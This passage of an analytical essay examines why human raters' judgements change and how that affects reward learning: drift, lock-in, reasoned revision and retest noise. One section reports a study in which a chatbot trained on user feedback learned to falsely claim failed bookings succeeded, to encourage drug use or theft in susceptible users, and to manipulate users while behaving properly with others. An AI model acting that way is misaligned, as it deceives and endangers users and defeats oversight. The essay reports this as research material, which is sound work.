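In the ten-round example, a system that maximises real-time or final reward would change the rater. With privileged reward, the result depends on which version of the rater the developer has chosen. Under the other five objectives, the system would not change her, assuming the changed rater would still give plain answers 1 point. Initial reward is the simplest of these five, but it has a problem, which Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet,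 although the life would make him unhappy. A system that serves his initial wants pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even after he has come to hate it.

Lock-in is the opposite failure, and it can affect whole populations. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose personal assistants pull them towards the values they used to hold. Each person also learns from circumstances, which keep changing. Leaving out friends and chance, and letting circumstances change at a steady speed $v$, their equations imply that a person's values trail behind the values that would suit the times by

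$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $w$ is how strongly the person learns from circumstances, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the person. If $\alpha$ is twice $\lambda$, the lag is three times what it would be without an assistant. Faster updating shrinks it. The result depends on the assumption that assistants pull people backwards, and the equations themselves offer no evidence of how strong the pull is. Frequent updating may also fail to free someone who is already locked in, as Carroll and colleagues point out, because she will sincerely repeat the preference the system has kept in place.

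Another option is to weight the different selves. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice combines the values of a person's past, present and future selves. If the rater's first and last standards have equal weight, changing her gets 9.9 points and leaving her alone gets 10. If the first standard's weight falls to 49%, changing her comes out ahead. The calculation also assumes that a point represents the same amount of satisfaction before and after the change. If the changed rater uses the scale more generously, her 18 points may represent no more satisfaction than the original 10.

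The hardest problem for all eight is that identical numbers can describe good influence and bad. Suppose the system offers the rater frank criticism of her reasoning instead of flattery. She gives it 0.2 at first, but after one uncomfortable round she learns to value it and gives it 2. The totals are again 18, 10 and 1.8, but now many people would want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but wants the nudges once she has exercised. The mathematics of the two cases is the same, so no formula based only on the reward functions can permit one and rule out the other.

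### Evidence that systems learn to influence, and that people change

The best demonstration of the training incentive is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, and to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted encouragement and would reward it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, it learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves and behaved properly with everyone else.

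Most of those simulated users rewarded what they already wanted or could not see that the chatbot was lying; their wants did not change. In the setting closest to the ten-round example, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking. Users who went ahead had a pleasant experience and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it does show that training can lead a chatbot to influence users early in a way that raises their later ratings. Two remedies, adding safety training and having another model filter out problematic conversations, worked only partly and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

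A large randomised trial provides evidence that real people change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. After each conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on several qualities.

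In the first session, raters scored the warmer versions 11 points higher than the colder ones on how engaging they were. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points a session, and those of the cold versions rose by about 0.19. Random error would have left both averages flat. Helpfulness ratings showed no real difference between warm and cold versions at any stage. Outdated ratings are therefore a greater risk for a developer who asks which reply is more enjoyable than for one who asks which is more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking AI in the long run.

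Participants had new conversations each day rather than rating one reply repeatedly, so some of the decline may reflect a model that had become repetitive. The trial also complicates the idea of a single changing reward. As the warm versions became less engaging, participants reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness rose faster with warmer versions. A thumbs-up could reflect enjoyment of the AI, which fell, or attachment to it, which grew.

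A month of use can also change whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to an AI every day, and among those assigned personal topics, the share who preferred to discuss personal matters with a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Their odds of preferring an AI at the end were about three times those of participants assigned impersonal topics, after adjusting for initial preferences. They may have come to like confiding in an AI, or they may have found it better at listening than they expected. The second would be learning, and the study's before-and-after question cannot distinguish between the two.

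Some changes in what people want fade quickly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 adults gave advice on three dilemmas and answered a questionnaire about their values after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, some discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's stated priorities towards personal concerns. Because both groups saw AI advice, the comparison isolates the effect of conversing. A rater who scores a chatbot right after talking to it may still be under such an effect.

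None of these experiments shows a system learning to raise its ratings by influencing real people. Williams and colleagues trained a system that learned to influence simulated users. The trials with real people measured changes that no system had learned to produce for that purpose.

### Judging from the end

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will change people and propose rules for how. Their approach, Constructive Alignment, has a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through courses of events that satisfy several constraints. One of these, reflective endorsement, takes the person's final standpoint:

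$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happened, $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the end, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how much she would then prefer that things had gone differently. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets how much regret is acceptable. This condition is appealing because people often value a change only after going through it. The rater who learned to welcome criticism would have refused it in the first round, and Diana would have refused her exercise.

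The objection is that a manipulated person may endorse the manipulation, so a system passes the test more easily the more thoroughly it changes someone. At the end of the ten rounds, the flattered rater is delighted and regrets nothing, so $D_{\text{refl}}$ is zero. Bob the believer is glad that someone showed him what he now takes to be the truth.

Besides this test, Kanwal and Tran limit how far a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline such as minimal intervention. If the distance between the rater's two tastes is 1, she spends nine rounds at that distance, so any total allowance below 9 blocks the flattery. It also blocks the lesson in criticism. For education, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead, which requires deciding beforehand that the change is educational. Their formula also compares average preferences. If a developer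 computed the average over all users, a system that transformed the preferences of 2% of them would barely change it.

A further constraint, epistemic integrity, does separate some of these cases. It forbids a system from making a person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape her preferences. It would protect Bob if the theories were false. It would also protect the rater if flattery convinced her that her drafts were better than they were, but not if she simply came to enjoy compliments. In that case, Kanwal and Tran would have to rely on their requirement that a person's passing wants not conflict too much with her deeper commitments, such as becoming a better writer. They leave open how to measure such conflict, how much to tolerate and which baseline to use, and they present the constraints as one possible set.

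A developer could also ask people in advance which changes they would welcome. Students who enrol on a course agree to be changed by it, for example, but few people would agree to become fonder of flattery. However, people may later contradict their advance instructions, and an assistant must still decide which request to follow. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that instruction and order her a burger.

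## The view that revisions are reasoning

A rater who changes her answer may have found that her first one was wrong. Suppose she compares two summaries of a drug trial and prefers A because it is shorter, then switches to B when she notices that A leaves out the drug's main side effect. She always wanted a summary that a patient could rely on, and she now sees that A isn't one, so her taste in summaries has not changed. Her first answer was not a random slip either, because she would have given it again if asked before she noticed the omission.

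On this view, such revisions can be reasoning because raters can give good or bad reasons for judging one reply more helpful or more honest than another. When a rater meets a better reason and revises, her later judgement takes account of something the earlier one missed. Her first answer was wrong when she gave it, so the developer should replace it with the later one instead of averaging the two. This differs from the noise view, on which both answers deserve weight, and from the drift view, on which each was right at the time.

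### Judgements, principles and reasons

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of this kind of correction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from considered judgements, which exclude those that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. People then look for principles that fit these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they may revise either, and they go back and forth until the two agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium and accepted that new cases or arguments could disturb it.

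Rawls was writing about justice, but a rater can revise her judgements and principles in the same way. If she believes that a medical summary must mention serious side effects, she cannot consistently prefer A, which omits them. She may switch to B or decide that her principle was too strict for a one-line summary, and either change could be a correction.

Psychologists have found that people search for reasons when a choice is hard. In *Reason-Based Choice* (1993), Shafir, Simonson and Tversky discuss a custody case between a parent who is average in every respect and one with marked strengths and marked weaknesses. Most people asked who should get custody picked the second parent, and so did most people asked who should be denied it. They argue that people look for strengths when answering the first question and weaknesses when answering the second. Someone who gives both answers has used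 only some of the relevant reasons each time, so she has grounds to revise once she sees the answers side by side.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, apply this idea to AI. They argue that people build preferences out of reasons and values, so a system that learns only from choices misses what the choices rest on. Their target is the usual model of a fallible chooser, Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of choosing option $c$ is

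$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

Here $U$ is the option's value to the person, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward difference multiplied by $\beta$.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer models in which people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Such a model gives more weight to decisions people reach after longer deliberation. A simple way to do this is to give careful answers a larger $\beta$. If a rater picks A quickly ($\beta = 1$) and later picks B after careful thought ($\beta = 3$), the best-fitting reward difference is about 0.45 in B's favour, whereas equal weights would give a tie. But the quick answer still pulls the estimate towards A, which is hard to justify if the rater picked A only because they missed the side effect.

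Proponents of this view also describe cases where a rater's judgement changes but neither judgement was a mistake. Two options can be good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they are not equally good. A rater who picks a warm reply one day and a precise one the next may have a sound reason both times.

### When a choice breaks a rule the chooser accepts

Several experiments have tested whether people correct themselves when they learn that a choice conflicts with a principle. Most use gambles, because the principles of rational choice under risk are exact and people often break them. Under one of these principles, the independence rule, mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which you prefer.

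A 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky gave the reasoning view little support. Participants faced problems in which people often break this rule or a close relative of it. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, few participants revised after the researchers explained the conflict. In a second experiment, participants read an argument for each side, made their choices and rated the arguments. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, call the results puzzling. Participants found the argument against the rule more compelling, even in a problem where most of them had obeyed it.

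Participants in that study heard about the principle only as it applied to a particular choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people whether they accepted a principle in general. For each of six rules, their 110 participants, mostly students, decided whether to have the rule determine their choices between gambles or to choose for themselves. One rule was that if you would pick an option from three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. About 85% accepted each rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing to any rule they were offered, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, which only about 10% accepted.

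Participants then chose between real gambles. Someone might pick a 20% chance of $10 from a set of three gambles, then choose a 40% chance of $6 when offered only those two. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not. Whenever participants broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and their choices on one screen and could change either, both or neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, focusing on the independence rule and its opposite.

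| Rule in conflict with the choice | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, in the laboratory (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, in the laboratory (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online (471) | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online (216) | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The remaining few per cent made other changes. The laboratory results fit the reasoning view well. People mostly gave up their choice when the rule was sensible and gave up the rule when it wasn't, so they weren't just deferring to whatever rule they were shown.

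The online results are much less encouraging, because people changed their choices to fit the silly rule as often as the sensible one. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices in 36% of conflicts with independence and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. If reflection led people to follow the rule, we would expect the more careful thinkers to follow it more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that such correlations are hard to interpret, but some of these revisions probably came from people who found a rule easier to follow than their own view.

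Leaving a conflict in place is also ambiguous. The most popular rule in the laboratory was never to take a gamble with a worse chance of reaching every prize level. Participants fixed only 29% of their conflicts with it, compared with 78% for the rule about removing an option. Few people would defend the worse gamble on reflection, so many participants who left the conflict in place may not have understood it or may not have thought it worth the effort to fix.

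Benjamin and colleagues avoided stating the rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments and presented the same choice in different ways, for example as a two-stage gamble and then as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students could keep both answers, change one or change both. The researchers also showed them pairs of answers that already matched. The 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later changed their answers to match in 46.0% of the conflicts but revised only 1.9% of the matching pairs, so inviting people to reconsider had almost no effect by itself.

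In 57% of their explanations for keeping different answers, students said the situations really differed, which amounts to rejecting the principle. In 25%, they said they did not mind which option they got. Violations of the six principles together fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end. But violations of one principle, that a later choice should not depend on having turned down a safe investment earlier, did not fall (13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end).

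The reasons students gave for revising do not fit the reasoning view neatly. In 46% of cases they said they had made a mistake, but in 38% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that deliberation helped students understand their preferences better. It could equally mean that students formed new preferences during the experiment.

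The share of choices that matched across the two sessions rose from 68.1% for the students' first answers to 72.2% for their final ones. This suggests the students moved slightly towards a settled view. If they had only been tidying up, their final answers might have been consistent within each session but unrelated between sessions.

All these experiments have an element of teaching. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes two main approaches and calls both a kind of "education" or "preaching". One introduces people to a rule in the abstract before showing them their conflicting choices, and the other confronts them with the conflict directly. Raters also work with much vaguer principles than these rules, such as "be helpful", so they have more room to decide that a principle does not apply.

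### What a calibrated rater's revisions look like

The reasoning view makes a prediction that researchers can test without judging anyone's reasons. Suppose a rater is 70% confident that A is the better reply, and she is calibrated, meaning that she is right about 70% of the time when she is 70% confident. She may become more or less confident as she learns more, but she should not be able to predict which. If she expected to be only 60% confident tomorrow, she would already have grounds to be 60% confident today. Let $p_0$ be her confidence in A given her present information $I_0$, and $p_1$ her confidence after learning more. Then

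$$\mathbb{E}[p_1 \mid I_0] = p_0$$

For example, checking the replies might have a 60% chance of raising her confidence to 90% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 40%. Her average confidence after checking would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, or 70%, the same as before.

This applies to confidence, not to choices. If she judges 100 such pairs and picks the reply she thinks is better, she picks A every time at first. After checking, she keeps A in about 60 pairs and switches to B in the other 40. The direction of those switches is predictable, because a rater who has picked A can only switch to B. A developer who stores only choices therefore cannot run the test. The test requires graded confidence on many different pairs, because one discovery can move every rater's confidence in the same direction on a single pair.

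If confidence moves in a predictable direction, either the first judgement or the later one is flawed. Suppose raters are 70% confident on average in replies that cite web links, and 50% confident after clicking the links. Their first judgements neglected the chance that a link was dead. A developer who knows this can discount first ratings of such replies without waiting for raters to click. Now suppose an assistant argues for one of two replies, and the raters know that a coin toss decided which. They end up 10 points more confident in whichever reply it defends. The coin toss carries no information about quality, so the assistant's advocacy has distorted their later judgements.

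A related check can detect noise. For a calibrated rater, the average squared change in confidence equals the average fall in her uncertainty, measured as $p(1-p)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_1 - p_0)^2\big] = p_0(1-p_0) - \mathbb{E}\big[p_1(1-p_1)\big]$$

In the example, both sides equal 0.06. If a rater keeps moving between 70% and 90%, her squared changes add up but she becomes no more certain, as we would expect from random error.

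One limit of these tests is that what people want can change predictably without any mistake on their part. A beginner may know that in a year she will find long explanations tedious and still have good reason to prefer them today.

Random slips can also produce a trend. Benjamin and colleagues found that their students' revisions leaned towards riskier investments. Their statistical model attributes this to a fall in random errors, with attitudes to risk unchanged, though they caution that this conclusion depends on the model being right. If 80% of people truly prefer the riskier option and everyone slips 20% of the time, 68% choose it. If slips fall to 10%, the figure rises to 74%, because more people had slipped away from the popular option than towards it. A trend in choices is therefore weaker evidence that raters neglected something at first than a trend in confidence among calibrated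 raters.

### Whose revision counts

A rater can have good reasons for a revision that a developer still should not follow, because raters do different jobs. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three such jobs in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

Under the **extension** model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, whose researchers said they were aligning it to their own preferences and screened contractors partly on how often they agreed with the researchers. Under this model, a rater's revision counts only if it brings her closer to what the designers would say, as when she notices a missing side effect that they would care about. If she decides that the company's policy on refusals is wrong, her revision doesn't count, however good her argument, unless she persuades the designers. When the designers change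 their minds, old labels become wrong even though no rater has revised anything.

Under the **evidence** model, a rating gives designers a reason to believe something. Sometimes this is a matter of fact, such as whether a reply gives the correct dose of a medicine. One rater who has looked up the dose should then outweigh four who guessed, because she has better information, and her discovery is a reason to correct their labels as well as her own.

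Ratings can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for example whether it finds the words of a popular song offensive. Suppose a rater reads a persuasive essay about the song and changes her mind. She may have reasoned well, but she is now less typical of people who have not read it. Her first answer is better evidence of what the community thinks today, and her second is evidence of what it might think after reading the essay. The developer has to decide which answer to train on.

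Under the **authority** model, raters settle a question because they represent the public, much as a legislature does. Coyne recommends this model for political controversies, such as whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. A representative who changes her vote does not have to prove that her reasons have improved, so within reasonable limits the revision counts because it is hers. But the procedure has to be fair, and a developer who invited only the winning side to reconsider would bias the result. Coyne argues that this model cannot be combined with extension, because correcting raters until they agree with the designers destroys the independence that gives them authority.

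Raters often do not know whose standards to apply. Coyne points out that an instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves them unsure whether to use company policy, community standards or their own view. A rater who gives her own opinion in the morning and guesses at company policy in the afternoon may appear to have revised her judgement even though she has not reconsidered anything.

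### Training on reasons as well as ratings

If revisions depend on reasons, a developer could collect the reasons. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this through conversation. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent gather apples on a small grid, where it and three other agents each owned an orchard. Each person taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour:

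1. The system picks a varied set of examples, and the person says whether the agent is respectful in each and why.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider.
3. The person explains why these features do or do not matter. If their view has changed, they go back and judge the examples again.
4. The system asks about a further example on which it is least sure of the person's answer.
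5. A language model reads the whole conversation and serves as that person's reward model, labelling new examples as respectful or not.

Participants then labelled 50 scenes themselves. The researchers compared the system with one that chose examples and collected explanations in the same way but had no reflective dialogue. Accuracy in predicting people's labels, adjusted for unequal numbers of each label, was 68% for the reflective version and 59% for the simpler one. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when any action would harm someone, and accuracy was 65% with reflective dialogue and 53% without. That gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27 points.

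The method needed little data. In the first study, the reflective system used four examples, while conventional models trained separately on 30 labels from each person reached only 59%. In the second, the reflective system used six examples and scored well below the best conventional models, which reached 79% with 30 labels.

These results are better evidence for collecting reasons than for trusting revisions. Only 7 of the 21 participants in the first study, and 1 of the 9 in the second, judged the examples again, so much of the gain probably came from people explaining views they already held. The system also helped to produce the views it was predicting. In interviews, several participants said that its suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant, and they labelled the 50 scenes after hearing those suggestions. Blair and colleagues present this as the benefit of reflection,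 but the accuracy figures would look the same if the system's suggestions had persuaded people to adopt a definition. Developers could use the predictability test to investigate this by varying at random which features the system suggests and checking whether people's definitions change to match.

### Reasons invented afterwards

The main objection to this view is that people may invent their reasons. Wu's raters sometimes defended a reply they had rejected, without noticing that he had put it in place of the one they chose. If a rater invents an explanation for a judgement she made for other reasons, revising the judgement to fit that explanation could make it worse. The custody example raises a similar worry, because the wording of the question seems to determine which reasons come to mind.

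One answer is that a reason can be good however the rater arrived at it. Anyone can check that Summary A leaves out the side effect, and the omission matters to patients whether the rater noticed it before she chose or only while defending her choice. This answer works for reasons based on something on the page, but it helps much less when a rater says that a reply sounds insincere.

The experiments on gambles offer another reply. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants accepted the rules before they made the choices that broke them, so they could not have invented the rules to justify those choices. People who were merely rationalising would also be expected to defend their choices, but participants in the laboratory changed the choice in nearly half of all conflicts. The online results weaken this reply, because participants there changed their choices to fit a bad rule just as readily.

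Asking raters for their reasons before they choose might lead them to invent fewer of them. Benjamin and colleagues review two papers in which people wrote down their reasons before choosing between gambles. In one, this removed the effect of describing the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. In the other, it reduced the effects of wording in all three experiments but didn't eliminate them. However, giving reasons can worsen performance on tasks that depend on feeling or sudden insight, perhaps because people favour what they can put into words. Requiring raters to justify every answer may therefore help them judge proofs but make them worse at judging jokes.

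A developer can also test a stated reason directly by changing only the feature it refers to. The rater who switched to B said that A left out the side effect. If she sees a version of A that includes it and goes back to preferring A, the omission probably drove her revision. If she still prefers B, the omission was not the whole explanation.

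## How much judgements move when nothing new has been learned

If 30 out of 100 raters change their answers after hearing an argument, the argument may have persuaded all 30 or none of them, because some raters would have changed their answers anyway. To find out how many, a researcher needs to show people the same item again without any argument, new fact or reminder of their first answer. The three views lead to different expectations about these repeat ratings.

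| | Noise | Preference drift | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often answers change | At the same rate, however long the gap | More often as the gap grows | Rarely, unless raters think again unprompted |
| Direction | Equal numbers each way | Often one way, if raters share the cause | Towards the answer favoured by reasons raters first missed |
| Difficulty | Mostly close calls | Close calls first, then clearer ones | Items with more to overlook |
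| Persistence | A rater who switches is as likely to switch back next time as not | Lasts until wants change again | Lasts unless the rater forgets the reason or finds a better one |

### Choosing between the same two patients

The most detailed evidence comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each description listed a few facts, such as the years of life the patient would gain and how many people depended on them. Researchers train ethical decision tools on choices like these and almost always ask each person only once.

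Participants answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and changed the order of the facts. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but the results come only from those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

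For each repeated pair, the researchers measured stability as the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 59% over twenty answers, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

In both studies, average stability was 99% or higher on the pairs where nearly everyone agreed and between 86% and 90% on the pairs that divided people. Boerstler and colleagues say in their abstract that people changed their answers to controversial cases 10–18% of the time, but the averages they report for these pairs imply 10–14%.

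Stability gives higher figures than test–retest agreement. If someone picks A eight times out of ten, two of their answers drawn at random will match only 64% of the time. Given how much participants varied, the second study's figures for divisive pairs correspond to test–retest agreement of roughly 80%. That is close to an earlier result that Boerstler and colleagues cite, in which 8–20% of people changed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

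These answers were not mostly guesses. On one pair, participants chose patient A 53% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing, but average stability on that pair was 86%, so most of the disagreement was between people who consistently gave opposite answers. Depending on the pair, 15 to 23 participants in the second study never changed their answer, while three or four had stability below 60%, about what guessing would produce. An average error rate doesn't show these differences between participants.

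### Close calls and careless answers

To measure how close each decision was, Boerstler and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each fact about a patient. The gap between two patients is then

$$d = \Big|\sum_j \beta_j\,(a_j - b_j)\Big|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the participant's weight for fact $j$, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the two patients' values. On the divisive pairs, participants were more stable when $d$ was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. The researchers estimated the weights from all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, so the method may build in a little of this link.

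The number of facts that differed between the patients mattered much less. In the second study, the patients differed on all five facts in one of the pairs with 99% stability, and also in the pairs that people found hardest. If people often changed their minds because they had overlooked something, we might expect more changes when more facts differed. Each study repeated only six pairs, so this is weak evidence against the reasoning view, but it fits the noise view well.

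Haste does not explain the changes either. On divisive pairs, participants took 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer on average when they departed from their usual choice than when they kept to it. Average stability was 92% among answers that took at least nine seconds, compared with 93% among all answers. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. However, the researchers had already discarded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check, so the data exclude some of the most careless work.

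Some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent person can choose differently on different days while applying the same priorities. This is a problem for anyone learning from such choices, because close calls reveal most about how a person trades one consideration against another but are also the choices they are least likely to repeat.

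The researchers also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers from each session, then checked how often the models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time, and models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. Models fitted to a simulated participant who always followed one rule agreed 89% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated participant never made mistakes, and someone with fixed priorities who sometimes gave the wrong answer to a close call would also have fallen short of 89%. A fairer comparison would include such mistakes in the simulation.

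### One research idea, rated twice

Experts have this problem too. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to judge research ideas in two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Each survey contained six AI-generated ideas and one from a recent paper in the participant's field, rewritten in the same format. The idea from the paper was the same in both surveys, and participants did not know it would be repeated. They gave every idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity.

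The overall scores for the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.586 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76). This statistic, an intraclass correlation, would be 1 if every scientist gave the same score twice, and about 0 if a scientist's two scores were no more alike than scores from two different scientists. Scientists in different areas rated different papers, so the statistic reflects lasting differences in both the quality of the ideas and the generosity of the raters. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score would have to move by more than 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from measurement error, and few revisions on an 11-point scale would be that large.

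The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, with an interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Zhang and colleagues tried eight ways of handling outliers and found rises between 0.31 and 0.48, only some of them statistically significant. **The study's evidence for instability is much stronger than its evidence for drift in one direction**, despite the word "drifts" in its title. Individual scientists often gave the idea a noticeably different score the second time, but the group's average may not have changed.

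The scientists' priorities seem to have changed little. The researchers estimated how strongly each of the eight criteria influenced the overall score and found no significant change in any of these weights between surveys, though a study of this size could miss moderate changes. If tastes were steadily changing, we might also expect scores to rise more when the gap between surveys was longer, but they did not.

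Scientists were inconsistent on the separate criteria too. Their agreement was 0.60 for originality but only 0.28 for clarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. So breaking a judgement into simpler questions does not guarantee steadier answers. The low figure for clarity may be partly due to its three-point scale, since most of the other criteria had four points.

### What an anchor item can correct

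The repeated idea also served as an anchor item, an unchanged item that people rate more than once so that researchers can separate changes in the raters' judgements from changes in the outputs. After the first survey, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the faculty members' scores. The adjusted evaluator then picked six ideas for each participant from the same pool of 100 candidates as before.

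The newly picked ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. Without an anchor, a developer would probably report this as a small success for the tuning. But scores for the unchanged idea had risen by more than that, and the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the anchor from their change on the AI ideas:

$$\text{corrected gain} = (\text{AI}_2 - \text{AI}_1) - (\text{anchor}_2 - \text{anchor}_1) \approx 0.29 - 0.44 = -0.15$$

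The AI ideas had not improved when measured against an idea that had not changed. On average, nearly three of the six ideas appeared in both surveys, which would have diluted any real gain. When the researchers excluded the repeated ideas, the raw gain was 0.57, and the corrected gain of 0.12 was still indistinguishable from zero.

The correction assumes that whatever made scientists score the anchor higher also raised their scores for the AI ideas by the same amount. That could be wrong, because participants had seen the anchor before, while most of the second set of AI ideas were new to them. If people give familiar ideas higher scores, subtracting the rise in the anchor's score would hide a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having a separate group of 24 people rate the same seven ideas in both surveys. Their scores rose by 0.13 on average, with an interval from −0.24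 to 0.51. Familiarity may therefore have had little effect, but the data do not rule out a rise as large as 0.44.

Using only one anchor per person also makes the correction imprecise. Individual scientists' scores for the anchor moved up or down so much that the average rise has a standard error of about 0.28, nearly as large as the original gain of 0.29 that the researchers were trying to check. The interval for the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original figure. Zhang and colleagues call the gains from tuning transient, a stronger claim than these numbers support. The anchor scores show that the raw improvement was poor evidence of better ideas, but they don't settle whether the ideas improved.

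If chance changes on different items are independent, using four anchors per person instead of one would halve the standard error. But seven ideas already took participants 20 to 30 minutes, and a longer survey might tire them and make their answers less consistent.

### Repeats in ordinary labelling

The closest evidence to everyday RLHF work is a very small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One reply in each pair drew on remembered facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again and favoured the same reply in 51 (68%). They were more consistent when their first judgement was "much better" (34 of 46 pairs, or 74%) than when it was "slightly better" (17 of 29, or 59%).

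That difference is in the direction the noise view predicts, but with so few pairs it could easily be due to chance. Even if we treat all 75 pairs as independent, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. The scale also had a midpoint, "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie. The error-rate formula assumes only two possible answers, so it is only a rough guide.

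Despite the small sample, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgements, which made up 291 of the 673 in which participants had stated a preference. Excluding the rest probably removed some noise, but also many informative close comparisons.

Researchers have been slow to make such checks routine in language labelling. In 2021, *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reported no known earlier hate-speech labelling that tested whether annotators agreed with themselves. It argues that this test is most valuable for subjective questions, because people may reasonably disagree with one another but should still agree with themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite two 2023 retests by Abercrombie and co-authors, one of them on hate speech, as evidence that annotators become less consistent as tasks get harder.

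Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, examined whether readers of language-technology papers find the phrase "rather than" annoying. Two annotators labelled 1,000 uses of it in two batches. In each batch, each annotator saw 40 of the early sentences again, hidden among the later ones. One gave the repeated sentences the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. Both had co-written the paper, so they had thought about the question far more than a typical rater would.

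The two annotators agreed with each other on about 74% of all the sentences, barely less often than the first annotator agreed with themselves, partly because both found most uses acceptable. But each agreed with themselves far more often than with the other about which uses were annoying. A developer who measured only overall agreement could easily mistake this steady difference in taste for carelessness.

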